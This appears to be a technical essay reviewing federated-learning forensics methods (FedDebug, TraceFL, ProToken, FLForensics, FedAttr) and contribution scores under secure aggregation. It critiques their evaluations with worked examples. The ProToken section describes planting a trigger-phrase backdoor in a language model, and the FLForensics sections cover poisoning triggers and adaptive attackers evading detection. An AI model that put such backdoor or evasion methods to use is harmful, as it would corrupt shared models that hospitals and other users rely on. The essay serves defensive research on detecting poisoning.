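The search also flags a client every time, even if nothing is wrong, so it is useful only when the developer already has reason to suspect a fault. To find several faulty clients, the developer removes the flagged client and searches again, but the algorithm has no rule for when to stop. Because the inputs are noise, the result is not about any particular scan. The search also does not show whether Client D behaves differently because it mislabelled its X-rays or because it is the only trauma centre.

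FedDebug also stores the clients' models and the metrics they report. Using these, the developer can step through past rounds in a simulation while the real training continues, rebuild the global model of a bad round without the faulty client, and restart training from there. Recording this data made the server take 48% longer to combine updates, but the added time was only about 1.2% of a round's training time.

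### FedDebug's results

In the main experiment, every training label of one client was wrong. FedDebug identified that client on every test input in all 36 settings, which covered 10 to 50 clients, three kinds of network and two image datasets. The search took about 2.1% of a round's training time.

Half of these settings were non-IID, but only in the sense that some clients had more data than others. The classes were spread at random, so no client resembled the trauma centre. Some other settings were harder:

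| Faulty clients | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10, with 40% of its labels wrong | ResNet | about 87.5% |
| 1 of 10, with 40% of its labels wrong | DenseNet | about 58% |
| 2 to 7 of 30 | ResNet | 97–100% |
| 2 to 7 of 50 | ResNet | 50–80% |
| 2 to 7 of 50 | DenseNet | 96–100% |
| 2 of 400 | DenseNet | 75% |

Missing a client with 40% wrong labels may not matter much for overall accuracy, which fell by only about 5% even when 70% of one client's labels were wrong. The drop with 50 clients is more worrying, because a federation of banks or hospitals could easily be that large. Gill and colleagues attribute the drop partly to each client having less training data.

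They define accuracy as the share of test inputs on which FedDebug finds the correct set of faulty clients. But one ResNet result is 66.7% on ten inputs, which is impossible under that definition. When there are several faulty clients, the figures probably give the share of those clients found, so 66.7% with three faulty clients would mean that FedDebug found two of them on average.

### How TraceFL splits a neuron among clients

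TraceFL starts from a real input and the label the global model gave it. Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023) introduced the method as *ProvFL*. They trace a neuron's value in the global model back to the clients whose weights produced it, and call this neuron provenance.

FedAvg makes this possible because each weight in the global model is an average of the clients' weights. A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results before applying an activation function, so the sum divides exactly into one part per client.

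1. The server runs the input through the global model and keeps the active neurons, by default those with an output above zero.
2. For each active neuron, it calculates the gradient $g$, which measures how much the model's output for the predicted label would change if the neuron's output changed slightly.
3. It calculates each client's part of the neuron's sum and multiplies it by the gradient.
4. It adds up each client's results over all active neurons and converts the totals into percentages.

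For one neuron with inputs $z^i$, the contribution of client $k$ is

$$c_k = g\,p_k \sum_i w_k^i z^i$$

where $w_k^i$ are the client's weights and $p_k$ is its share of the training data.

Take a neuron with inputs (1, 2) and a gradient of 2, and two clients with equal amounts of data.

| | Client A | Client B | Global model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.25) |
| Weights × inputs | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
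| × share of data | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1.0 |
| × gradient | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |

The clients' contributions, 2.5 and −0.5, add up to the global model's 2.0. To turn them into percentages, TraceFL uses the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each contribution and divides by the total:

$$\frac{e^{2.5}}{e^{2.5}+e^{-0.5}} \approx 95\%$$

Client B gets the other 5%, although it pushed the neuron in the opposite direction.

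The inputs (1, 2) come from the previous layer of the global model. Running each client's model separately would give different inputs, and Gill and colleagues argue that this would leave out the effect of the other clients. The split of the neuron's value is exact, but the gradient describes only small changes. Removing a client can change many neurons a lot, so its calculated contribution only estimates what would happen without it.

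### TraceFL's results

Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2025), in *TraceFL*, tested the renamed method on six datasets: two of ordinary images, two of medical images (colon tissue and abdominal CT scans) and two of text. They used ResNet and DenseNet for images, and GPT and BERT for text. TraceFL identified a responsible client in about 99% of cases for both images and text.

TraceFL did as well with more clients. Gill and colleagues report 99.5% with 1,000 clients and GPT. But only 10 to 50 clients took part in any round of their experiments, and TraceFL chooses among the clients in one round, so this result doesn't show that it can pick out one client from a thousand.

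TraceFL identified faulty clients with about 99% accuracy, and FedDebug with only 32%. FedDebug had scored 100% in its own paper, where clients had similar mixes of classes, but the new experiments gave clients different classes. FedDebug's designers now say that it assumes similar data and cannot tell faulty clients from unusual ones when the classes differ. Its random inputs were only part of the problem. In the 2023 experiments, replacing them with real test images raised FedDebug's accuracy from 32% to 60% with FedAvg, but lowered it from 37% to 31% with another aggregation rule, FedProx.

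TraceFL took 3.7 seconds on average to identify a client, compared with 1.1 seconds for FedDebug, because TraceFL has to calculate gradients. Both are fast enough to use on individual complaints from a hospital.

The researchers also tested TraceFL with differential privacy, which adds random noise to a model's weights to make individual training examples harder to recover. These are the results for GPT on DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries:

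| Noise | Sensitivity setting | Accuracy of the global model | Accuracy of TraceFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 15 | 97.4% | 100% |
| 0.006 | 10 | 97.9% | 100% |
| 0.012 | 15 | 88.8% | 100% |

This may be because TraceFL adds up contributions from a very large number of neurons, so much of the noise cancels out. Gill and colleagues give a less likely reason, that the noise affects neurons and TraceFL works at the level of neurons, which doesn't explain much.

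### What counts as the responsible client

To calculate these accuracies, Gill and colleagues had to decide which clients counted as responsible for each prediction. For a correct prediction of "cat", they counted any client in the round whose training data included cats. They then checked whether the client at the top of TraceFL's list was one of them.

A client can hold examples of a label without having caused a prediction of that label. Suppose the global model labels a fracture as a tumour. The cancer centre has 300 correctly labelled tumour scans, and the general hospital has labelled 30 fractures as tumours by mistake. Both have data with the label "tumour", so under this definition TraceFL would count as correct if it named either, but only the general hospital has labels to correct. Jia and colleagues had the same difficulty with honest clients.

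The definition also makes the test easier when more clients hold the label. If three of the ten clients in a round have cat images, a random guess is correct 30% of the time, and if all ten have them, every answer is correct. TraceFL's accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers made the clients' data more alike, but chance accounts for more of the result in those settings. The 2023 experiments are better evidence because they used a very uneven split, in which many clients probably lacked any given label. TraceFL still averaged 97% accuracy, so it does find clients that trained on the label.

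A high score is also weak evidence that the global model has learned anything useful. In the sample output included with Gill, Anwar and Gulzar's code for *TraceFL*, the global model classified only 19% of handwritten digits correctly, yet TraceFL's accuracy in that round was 100%, on six inputs. For an image of an 8, TraceFL assigned 98% of the responsibility to the only client listed as responsible for that label.

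The experiments with faulty clients define a correct answer more strictly, because the researchers created the errors themselves. In the 2023 version, two of the ten clients in each round had changed labels, for example from "coat" to "T-shirt", and TraceFL had to find them. Honest clients could also have T-shirts, so naming any client with that label wasn't enough. TraceFL's 98% in this test is therefore more convincing than its 99% on correct predictions, though the test covers only two simple datasets and one small network.

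A server could test the causal claim directly by averaging the round's models again without the named client and checking whether the prediction for that one input changes. The reported accuracies do not come from this leave-one-out test, which would also show the administrator whether removing the client from that round would have prevented the error.

### When many clients hold the label

Sometimes no single client is necessary for a prediction. Suppose three hospitals count equally in the average, their weights give a neuron values of 3, 2 and 2, and the model predicts "tumour" whenever the average is above 1. The average is 2.33. Without the first hospital it would be 2, and without either of the others it would be 2.5, so removing any one hospital wouldn't change the prediction. With a gradient of 2, TraceFL still attributes 49% of the prediction to the first hospital and 25% to each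 of the others.

When contributions are summed over many neurons, softmax can make a small lead look decisive. If the three hospitals' total contributions were 20, 17 and 17, the first would have 37% of the sum, but softmax would give it 91%. An administrator who saw only the softmax percentages would probably investigate that hospital, even though all three had contributed similar amounts.

Gill and colleagues suggest reading the percentages as TraceFL's confidence and basing hospitals' rewards on them. The example shows that they are poorly suited to either use, because adding 3 to one client's total multiplies its percentage relative to the others by about 20, whether the totals are near 20 or near 200. The Shapley value would be a better basis for payment because it divides the actual gain. For an investigation, the server should at least show the totals before softmax.

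Gill and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping data is a problem. In one of their examples, three of seven hospitals have images of the same cancer-related tissue. They therefore rank all the clients, so that an administrator can look beyond the first. But a ranking doesn't show how many clients to take seriously, and an accuracy score that requires only one correct client doesn't measure whether the rest of the list is right.

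### Planting a response with a known source

In *ProToken*, Gill, Humayun and colleagues (2026) extended the method to language models and changed how they tested it. They argue that nobody can rigorously assess whether an attribution is correct without verifiable ground truth. Attributions are especially hard to check for a language model, because an answer may come from its original training instead of from any client.

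They therefore planted a backdoor in two of six clients, which trained the model to refuse any prompt containing a trigger phrase. The other four never saw the trigger, so if the global model responded to it with that refusal, the behaviour must have come from the two backdoored clients. This is a much better definition of a responsible client than one based on labels.

ProToken splits values among clients at selected layers near the end of the model and adds the results over every word or word fragment the model generates. It identified one of the two planted clients in 98.6% of cases on average, across four models and four subjects. Accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% and was lowest in the first rounds, before the model had learned the backdoor properly. With 25 planted clients out of 55, accuracy averaged 92% for one model and 95% for another.

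Chance matters here too, because naming any planted client counts as correct. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time with six clients and about 45% with 55. Gill and colleagues also measured accuracy using one layer at a time and found 66% with gradients and 36% without. Since 36% is barely better than guessing, most of the accuracy above chance appears to come from the gradients. Gill and colleagues nevertheless describe the version without gradients as retaining a meaningful signal.

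### Credit for earlier rounds

A client's weights are the global model it received plus its update, $w_k = w_t + \Delta_k$. TraceFL uses all of $w_k$, so it also divides credit among the clients for what the model had learned before the round.

In the worked example, suppose both clients started the round with weights of (0.5, 0.5) for the neuron. Those starting weights alone would give the neuron a value of 1.5.

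| | Client A | Client B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the previous global model | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| From this round's update | 1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| TraceFL's contribution | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |

The neuron's positive value came from earlier rounds, and this round's updates reduced it overall. TraceFL still assigns the whole value to A and B, including any part that came from the earlier updates of clients absent this round.

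When clients have equal amounts of data, they get equal inherited credit, which softmax cancels, so the 95% in the example depends only on the difference between the two updates. Otherwise, the client with more data gets more inherited credit. If A had 80% of the data, B had 20% and neither changed the model, TraceFL would give A 86% of the responsibility for this neuron. The trauma centre, which has half the scans in the first section's example, could therefore get most of the blame for an error that was already in the model. ProToken avoids this by leaving out the clients' shares of the data, but then it doesn't account for the greater influence that large clients have on the average.

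In *FedAttr*, Zhang, Guo and Huang (2026) found a similar problem when they tried to identify clients that had trained a shared language model on documents without permission. The documents contained a watermark, a hidden pattern that a model picks up in training and a detector can recognise. Once the shared model had picked it up, innocent clients' models contained it too. Testing each client directly produced a false positive rate above 57%, even with full access to the updates.

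Their solution was to run the detector on the global model before and after adding a client's update and to use only the difference. They then combined these differences over $T$ rounds:

$$Z_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_i^{(t)}$$

A consistent signal grows with $\sqrt{T}$, while the random variation stays about the same size. Within five rounds, this identified every client that had used the documents and none that hadn't. The experiment concerned watermarks and clients that followed the protocol, so it doesn't show that the same correction would make TraceFL reliable. But TraceFL could easily report the inherited part separately, as in the table above, and alert the administrator when most of a prediction came from earlier rounds.

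FedAttr also works with secure aggregation, whereas TraceFL needs each client's weights. The server requests the summed updates of random groups with and without a given client, and uses the average difference to estimate that client's update. The other clients' updates make the estimate noisy, which protects some of the client's privacy. Combining several rounds compensates for the noise. FedAttr added 6.3% to the training time.

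Separating out the inherited part still doesn't identify clients absent from the round being examined. Gill and colleagues list missing clients among the challenges of federated learning, but TraceFL's formula covers only the clients in that round. If a server with 1,000 clients picks ten per round, a particular attacker has a 1% chance of being in the final round. ProToken's larger experiment hardly tested this problem, because 25 of its 55 clients were planted and, with ten clients per round, the chance that a round included no planted clients was about one in a thousand. To name a client that poisoned the model and then left, the server must also keep and score updates from earlier rounds.

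## FLForensics: tracing an attack after the model is deployed

TraceFL looks for the client behind an error in a single round. FLForensics (Jia and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) adds up evidence from many rounds, so it can identify a client that poisoned the model early and then left. Suppose a few months after a federation of hospitals starts using its model, a radiologist finds a tumour scan that the model labelled "fracture". The scan has a small white square in one corner. The server has kept the global model and the clients' updates from every tenth round, and the administrator wants to know which clients taught the model to respond to the square.

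Tracing an attack after deployment is useful only if poisoned updates get past the aggregation rule. They often did when Jia and colleagues tried three attacks on each of five datasets. FLTrust kept the attack success rate below 25% in 7 of the 15 combinations, and FLAME did so in 10. In the five where FLAME failed to do so, between 47% and 99% of the attacked inputs got the attacker's label.

### The influence score

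The server starts with the scan, $x$, and the wrong label, $y$. It computes the cross-entropy loss $\ell(w)$, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model with parameters $w$ gives to "fracture" for this scan. The loss falls as the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

If a round of training changes the parameters only slightly, the gradient of the loss predicts how much the loss will change:

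$$\ell(w_{t+1}) \approx \ell(w_t) + \nabla\ell(w_t)^\top (w_{t+1}-w_t)$$

Adding up all $R$ rounds cancels the losses in between and leaves the total fall:

$$\ell(w_0)-\ell(w_R) \approx -\sum_{t=0}^{R-1} \nabla\ell(w_t)^\top (w_{t+1}-w_t)$$

To score client $i$, the server replaces the global model's change, $w_{t+1}-w_t$, with the change that this client's update would have made on its own. That change is $\alpha_t\Delta_i^t$, where $\alpha_t$ is a multiplier that the server applies to every combined update. The sum covers only the stored rounds $\Omega$ (the check points) in which the client was among the participants $C_t$:

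$$s_i = -\sum_{t\in\Omega,\; i\in C_t} \alpha_t\, \nabla\ell(w_t)^\top \Delta_i^t$$

Here is the calculation for one client, with two parameters, two check points and $\alpha_t = 1$:

| Check point | Gradient of the loss | Client's update | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 10 | (−2, 1) | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Round 20 | (−1, 1) | (0.1, −0.2) | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 |
| **Influence score** | | | **0.8** |

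Both updates raised the model's confidence that the scan shows a fracture, so the client's score is positive. A client whose updates lowered that confidence would have a negative score.

The formula uses the client's update, not its whole model, so unlike TraceFL it doesn't give clients credit for what the global model had already learned. But it treats each client as if it had been alone in the round. With plain averaging and equal weights, the fall in the loss is roughly the average of the clients' scores, not their sum, so the scores rank clients without dividing the error among them. The formula also ignores how much of an update the server used. If FLAME rejected all of a client's updates, that client had no effect on the model but could still have the highest score. Scoring rejected updates helps the server find attackers, but a high score does not prove that a client caused the error.

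### A second input

Honest clients with many examples of the attacker's chosen label, such as the trauma centre, also have high scores. I'll call them label-rich.

Jia and colleagues separate them from attackers with a second input that the attackers haven't altered. The server gives it the same label, "fracture", and calculates another score, $s'_i$, from the same stored updates. The trauma centre pushes the model towards "fracture" on both inputs, so both its scores are high. The attackers trained the model to predict "fracture" when the input contains a white square, which has little effect on an input without one, so their second score is low.

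The second input can be a real fracture scan or an image of random pixels. Random pixels are more convenient because the server may have no scans of its own. In the experiments, the choice changed the share of correctly classified clients by at most two percentage points.

The server then groups the clients by their two scores using HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that SHERPA and FLAME also use. Before measuring distances, it divides each score by its range across all clients. Otherwise, if $s$ ran from 0 to 100 and $s'$ from 0 to 1, $s'$ would hardly affect the distances.

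Any group with a positive average $s$ is a suspect. For each suspect group, the server divides the average $s'$ by the average $s$. It also calculates this ratio for all the suspect groups together and flags every group whose own ratio is no higher than the pooled one. These are the results for a malicious group and a label-rich group of equal size:

| Group | $s$ | $s'$ | $s'/s$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
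| Malicious clients | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.13 | flagged |
| Label-rich honest clients | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.29 | not flagged |
| Other honest clients | −0.2 | 0.1 | – | not a suspect |
| **Both suspect groups together** | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 | the limit |

Using $s$ alone, the server could hardly distinguish clients that score 0.8 from clients that score 0.7. The second score clearly separates them, and the administrator can explain the difference: "These clients' updates made the model classify this scan as a fracture, but barely affected whether it classified another input as a fracture."

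That is good evidence that the clients' data linked something in the scan to the label, but it doesn't prove intent, because an innocent scanner mark could produce the same two scores.

### What the theorems cover

Jia and colleagues prove that attackers and label-rich honest clients have first scores at least as high as those of other honest clients, and that an attacker's gap $s'-s$ is no larger than an honest client's. The proofs rest on these assumptions:

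- **Local linearity:** the loss changes in a straight line between the global model and each client's local model, so the first-order approximation is exact.
- **The definition of poisoning:** at every check point, an attacker's update on its own would leave the loss on the attacked input no higher than any honest client's update would, and the loss on the second input no lower.
- **Label-rich advantage:** a label-rich client's local model has a loss on the attacked input no higher than that of an honest client with few examples of the label.
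- **Full records:** every client takes part in every check point, and the second input is a real example of the attacker's label.

The proofs are short because the definition assumes most of the conclusion. By definition, attackers do better than honest clients on the attacked input and worse on the other input, and linearity turns these differences in loss into differences in score. The theorems therefore explain why the method works against attackers that fit the definition, but they are not evidence that real attackers fit it.

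A compromised trauma centre would not fit it. If the attacker adds scans with white squares to the centre's own fracture scans, the centre's updates will lower the loss on both inputs, and the centre may look like any other label-rich client. An attacker that trains honestly in some rounds doesn't fit it either.

The experiments also depart from the theorems. Jia and colleagues rescaled every update to length 1 before scoring it, which can reverse the clients' ranking. Suppose an attacker's update has length 4 and lowers the loss by 0.4, while an honest client's has length 1 and lowers it by 0.2. The attacker's update has the larger effect, but after rescaling it scores 0.1 and the honest client's scores 0.2. The second input was also, by default, random pixels instead of a real example.

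The algorithm compares ratios, so it needs a step from gaps to ratios, and that step contains a mistake. Jia and colleagues state that if an attacker and an honest client both have positive first scores, the attacker's ratio is no higher than the honest client's. This can fail when the second scores are negative. An attacker at (0.8, −0.1) and an honest client at (0.2, −0.05) satisfy the theorems, but their ratios are −0.125 and −0.25, so the honest client looks more suspicious. The theorems also don't cover whether HDBSCAN will group the right clients together.

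Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold in practice and rely on experiments for those cases.

### Experiments

Four of the five datasets had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The fifth, ImageNet-Fruits, had 40 clients and 8 attackers. All the attackers poisoned every round, and the server used FedAvg. The table shows the share of clients that FLForensics classified correctly:

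| Dataset | Scaling | ALIE | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST (digits) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 98% | 100% | 97% |
| ImageNet-Fruits (photographs) | 100% | 100% | 95% |

FLDetector did far worse in most of these tests, but the comparison is unfair because FLForensics starts with an attacked input, whereas FLDetector has to work without one during training.

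A fairer baseline is a version of FLForensics that uses only the first score and flags every suspect group. It flagged between 10% and 16% of the honest clients in 13 of the 15 combinations, while the full method never flagged more than 4%. Most of the protection for honest clients therefore comes from the second input.

Jia and colleagues also adapted Poison Forensics, which looks for poisoned examples in pooled training data, and gave it the clients' raw data, which a federated server never has. It still flagged 12.5% of the honest clients on CIFAR-10 under the scaling attack. Under the same attack on Sentiment140, it classified 99% of clients correctly, slightly better than FLForensics.

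FLForensics still worked well when the number of attackers changed. With 40% of the clients malicious, it missed 5% of them and flagged no honest clients. It did worse when the clients' data was less similar. When 70% of each class's examples went to one group of clients, up from 50% in the main tests, it missed 15% of the attackers. In a clean-label attack, where the attackers alter training images but keep the correct labels, it found every attacker but also flagged 6% of the honest clients.

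The results for the scaling attack are less informative than they look, because the server had rescaled every update to length 1, which cancels the attackers' multiplication. FLForensics made no mistakes whether attackers multiplied their updates by 0.5 or by 40, but the multiplier could affect the scores only indirectly, through the global model.

The grouped split of the data also helped, because on the image datasets with 100 clients it gave each class about ten similar clients, enough for HDBSCAN to find a cluster. The training schedule probably helped too. Clients made one pass over their data per round for 1,000 to 2,000 rounds, so each round changed the model only a little, which suits a first-order approximation. A federation that trains for 50 rounds with bigger updates would get less accurate scores.

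All these figures come from the paper that introduced FLForensics. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of 10 attacks and 21 defences, found that several popular ones performed worse than earlier papers had reported, so I would want an independent test before relying on FLForensics to expel a hospital.

### Removing the flagged clients

After flagging clients, the server can train a new model without them. Jia and colleagues did this for the edge attack on CIFAR-10, where FLForensics had found 18 of the 20 attackers. The attack success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%, and ordinary accuracy rose from 81.9% to 82.8%.

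Retraining without the flagged clients is also the best available check on the accusation, and the server has to do it only once for the whole group. If the new model labels the scan correctly, the flagged clients' updates were probably necessary for the error. Jia and colleagues report the success rate over many inputs, but not whether the label on the original input changed. They also didn't retrain without 18 randomly chosen clients, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from removing the right ones.

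### Attackers that adapt

Jia and colleagues also tested attackers that changed their behaviour in ways that might help them avoid detection. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10 under the scaling attack:

| Attackers' behaviour | Attack success rate | Attackers missed | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison every round | 68.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Poison each round with probability 0.5 | 54.5% | 10% | 1.3% |
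| Poison each round with probability 0.2 | 20.0% | 35% | 1.3% |
| Poison every tenth round | 11.6% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Put the trigger in a random place each time | 10.2% | 30% | 0% |

Detection got worse mostly where the attack had become weak. Jia and colleagues conclude that attackers must choose between evading FLForensics and keeping their success rate. But attackers that poisoned half the rounds kept most of their success, and two of the 20 escaped detection.

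### If nobody attacked the input

The limit is the pooled ratio, a weighted average of the suspect groups' ratios, so at least one group must be at or below it. If there is only one suspect group, its ratio equals the limit and the server flags it. FLForensics therefore always flags at least one client once it has a suspect group, even if every client is honest.

Suppose the radiologist's scan has no white square and the model simply made a mistake. Two groups of hospitals have many fracture cases, and their scores are (0.7, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.8). Their ratios are 1.29 and 1.33, and the pooled ratio is 1.31. The server therefore flags the first group, even though both groups are honest and their ratios differ only slightly.

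Something similar happened in the experiments. The attack almost never worked with a 2 × 2 pixel trigger and never worked with a black one. In both tests FLForensics missed all 20 attackers and flagged 10 honest clients. About 10 clients have extra examples of any one class, so the flagged clients were probably the label-rich ones. Jia and colleagues treat the missed attackers as unimportant because the attack had failed, which is reasonable, but the false accusations would still matter to honest clients such as hospitals.

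The pooled limit also makes the explanation misleading. Suppose the server reports to the malicious group in the earlier example that its ratio was 0.13 and the limit was 0.67. The group might infer that a ratio of 0.75 would have passed. But if its second score had been 0.6 instead of 0.1, its ratio would have been 0.75 and the limit would have risen to 1.0, so the server would still have flagged it. With two suspect groups, the server always flags the one with the lower ratio, so an accurate explanation would be that the group's ratio was lower than the other's.

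FLForensics therefore needs separate evidence that someone attacked the input. An administrator may be able to see the white square. If not, Jia and colleagues propose a check based on the same scores. If every suspect group's ratio lies between 0.2 and 5, the two inputs had similar effects, and the server concludes that nobody attacked the first one. In the earlier example, the malicious group's ratio of 0.13 is outside this range, so the server goes ahead. If the only suspects are the two honest groups, their ratios of 1.29 and 1.33 are inside the range, so the server stops and flags nobody.

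The check correctly classified 96% of 50 attacked inputs and 98% of 50 ordinary errors. Those rates are good, but most of a deployed model's errors are ordinary. If 10 of 1,000 errors came from an attack, the check would find nearly all 10 and also mislabel about 20 ordinary errors as attacks. About two-thirds of the investigations would then start from an input that nobody had attacked, and the server would still flag at least one client in each.

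FLForensics also fails on untargeted attacks, as Jia and colleagues found, because they leave no unaffected input to use for comparison.

### A single attacker

Small federations pose another problem because Jia and colleagues set HDBSCAN to ignore any group with fewer than seven members. Their main tests always had at least eight attackers. For the dataset with eight, they entered every client's scores twice, so the attackers counted as 16.

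Suppose instead that one hospital out of 50 is malicious, with scores of (0.8, 0.1), and ten honest hospitals are label-rich, with scores of (0.7, 0.9). The attacker is an outlier, which the server compares with the limit separately. The only suspect group is the honest one, so the limit is 1.29, and the server flags the attacker and all ten honest hospitals. If the server first checks whether anyone attacked the input, it misses the attacker instead. The check covers only groups, and the honest group's ratio of 1.29 is inside the range, so the server concludes that there was no attack.

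A server could also apply the check to outliers, since the attacker's ratio of 0.13 is suspicious. The server would then have to fix the rule for outliers, which as printed doesn't require a positive first score. For example, a children's hospital with scores of (−0.2, 0.5) made the model less likely to call the scan a fracture, but its ratio of −2.5 is below any limit in these examples, so the server would wrongly flag it as a cause of the error.

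### Keeping the updates

This tracing is possible only if the server decides to keep updates before anyone knows of an attack. It can't calculate the scores in advance and delete the updates, because the scores depend on an input that nobody has found yet. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), which is about tracing poisoned code suggestions, notes that federated learning methods typically assume gradient information was stored during training, so they do not extend to code-completion models, whose gradients are not retained.

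For CIFAR-10, 150 check points from 100 clients took up 15.22 gigabytes. With only 50 check points, the server still classified every client correctly. With 10, it found all the attackers but also flagged three honest clients.

Larger networks need far more storage. Jia and colleagues report 22.20 gigabytes for ImageNet-Fruits, with 100 checkpoints, 40 clients and a ResNet-50 network. A standard ResNet-50 has over 23 million parameters, so at four bytes each these updates would take about 375 gigabytes. The reported figure fits a network about a sixteenth of that size, so they may have used a smaller variant.

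Storage also depends on how often each client takes part. When the server picked only 10% of the clients per round, FLForensics still made no mistakes, but the server had stored every round instead of every tenth. This took no more space because each round had a tenth as many updates. Each client appeared about 150 times. In a federation of a million phones, a client might appear once or not at all, leaving little to add up.

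An archive held only by the server is also weak evidence in a dispute, because a flagged hospital cannot tell whether the stored update is the one it sent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verifiable federated learning, suggests that accountability mechanisms should provide "portable, checkable evidence" linking a released model to a record of local training and aggregation. As a simple first step, each hospital could digitally sign its updates, so that any later change would invalidate the signature. This would show that an update came from the hospital, but not what data the hospital had used.

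The archive is also a privacy risk. Jia and colleagues assume that nobody compromises the server, and see no extra risk in that case. They add that an attacker who controlled the server before training could save the updates anyway, but that the archive does add risk if someone breaks in afterwards. For hospitals, that last case deserves more weight than they give it. An intruder who arrives a year after training would get each hospital's updates from up to 150 rounds, labelled with the hospital's name, instead of only the global model.

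*Where Does This Data Come From?* describes how a malicious server can use updates to infer which client holds a particular record. If the clients are hospitals, this could reveal where a patient was treated. An intruder who only had the archive couldn't use the strongest version of the attack, because it interferes with training, but could still try the weaker, passive attacks that the paper uses for comparison.

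Secure aggregation would rule out both the archive and FLForensics in the form described here. A federation that wants to trace attacks could reduce the risk by keeping 50 checkpoints instead of 150, encrypting them, and requiring several hospitals to agree before anyone can open them. It would also have to set a date for deleting them. It could not trace a backdoor discovered after that date.

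## Whether scores and explanations can be manipulated

A federation that uses secure aggregation instead of keeping an archive can still score its clients, but only from figures the clients calculate themselves. Other explanations depend on a validation set, a few reference inputs or the method that draws a heat map. A client with money or access at stake has a reason to exploit whatever the server relies on. Pejo points out that a server can use contribution scores to make a model more robust, but that attackers can also manipulate the scores.

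### Figures that clients report themselves

Under secure aggregation, the server can measure only two models in each round, the global model before the updates and the one after. Client $i$ also knows its own update, so it can measure two more, the old model with only its update added and the new model with its update removed. Together, ten clients and the server can measure 22 of the 1,024 client groups that the Shapley value needs.

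Leave-one-out needs the new model without client $i$, which only client $i$ can build. Each client therefore has to calculate its own score on a test set that the server sends to everyone, and the server can't check the result.

Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, propose two better scores for this situation. The first, Fair-Private, averages the client's gain when it joins last and its gain when it joins first, then rescales the results so that they add up to the total:

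$$\alpha_i = \frac{[v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})] + [v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing)]}{2}, \qquad \text{FP}(i) = \frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j \alpha_j}\,v(N)$$

Clients still report on themselves. In the second score, Everybody-Else, they report on the others. Client $j$ measures how much the others add to its own update and how much they achieve without it:

$$r_j = [v(N)-v(\{j\})] + [v(N\setminus\{j\})-v(\varnothing)]$$

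Client $i$'s score uses every report except its own:

$$e_i = \frac{1}{2(n-1)^2}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j, \qquad \text{EE}(i) = \frac{e_i}{\sum_j e_j}\,v(N)$$

The reasoning is that client $i$ is in every group of "others" in this sum, while each other client is missing from one.

In the earlier example with clients A, B and C, accuracy started at 10% and ended at 66%. If $v$ is the gain over the starting model, the scores are:

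| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain with this client alone | 50 | 50 | 10 | – |
| Gain with the other two | 40 | 40 | 60 | – |
| Shapley value | 28.7 | 28.7 | −1.3 | 56 |
| Leave-one-out | 16 | 16 | −4 | 28 |
| Fair-Private | 26.8 | 26.8 | 2.4 | 56 |
| Everybody-Else | 21.5 | 21.5 | 13.0 | 56 |

Both new scores put C last, but neither reveals that C did slight harm.

### The properties proved

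Jaramillo Velez and colleagues prove that both scores satisfy efficiency and symmetry and need only the models available under secure aggregation. Fair-Private also satisfies the null player property. Neither score is additive, because of the rescaling. Their claim that no score can be additive, efficient and compatible with secure aggregation is too broad as stated. The server could take the leave-one-out scores and divide the missing 28 points equally, which would give A and B 25.3 each and C 5.3. That score has all three properties, though it fails the null player property.

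Everybody-Else also fails the null player property. In the paper's example, a client that adds nothing to any group receives a quarter of the total. The authors consider this a minor drawback because a free rider in federated learning would probably send noise instead of a zero update.

Clients' scores differ less in larger federations. With $v(\varnothing)=0$, each report equals $2(v(N)-\alpha_j)$, so $e_i$ is $\alpha_i/(n-1)^2$ plus a constant shared by all clients. If a federation paid nine clients in proportion to this score, and their gains added up, a client that contributed nothing would get 10.9% of the total and one that contributed everything would get 12.5%.

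By the same algebra, the two scores rank clients identically if everyone reports honestly and the $\alpha$ values have a positive sum. The choice between them therefore depends on payment and on how much the server distrusts the reports.

### Accuracy under honest reporting

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues tested the scores on three medical image datasets and CIFAR-10, with nine clients and non-IID data. They compared each ranking with one from a Shapley approximation that combines all rounds and needs every individual update. These are the Spearman correlations for scores calculated in the tenth round, along with those for a score that measures how similar a client's model is to the global model:

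| Dataset | Leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Brain scans | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Tissue samples | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

They also computed the true Shapley value by retraining a model for every group. Everybody-Else scores correlated with it at 0.84 to 0.97, while leave-one-out scores correlated at 0.48 to 0.75. This is impressive for scores that need only two measurements per client.

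The rankings were less accurate early in training. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for Everybody-Else was 0.78 in round 5 and 0.97 in round 15. The correlation fell as the federation grew, to between 0.84 and 0.87 with 15 clients. Unlike most of the detectors in earlier sections, the scores worked better when clients' data differed more, because similar clients are hard to rank.

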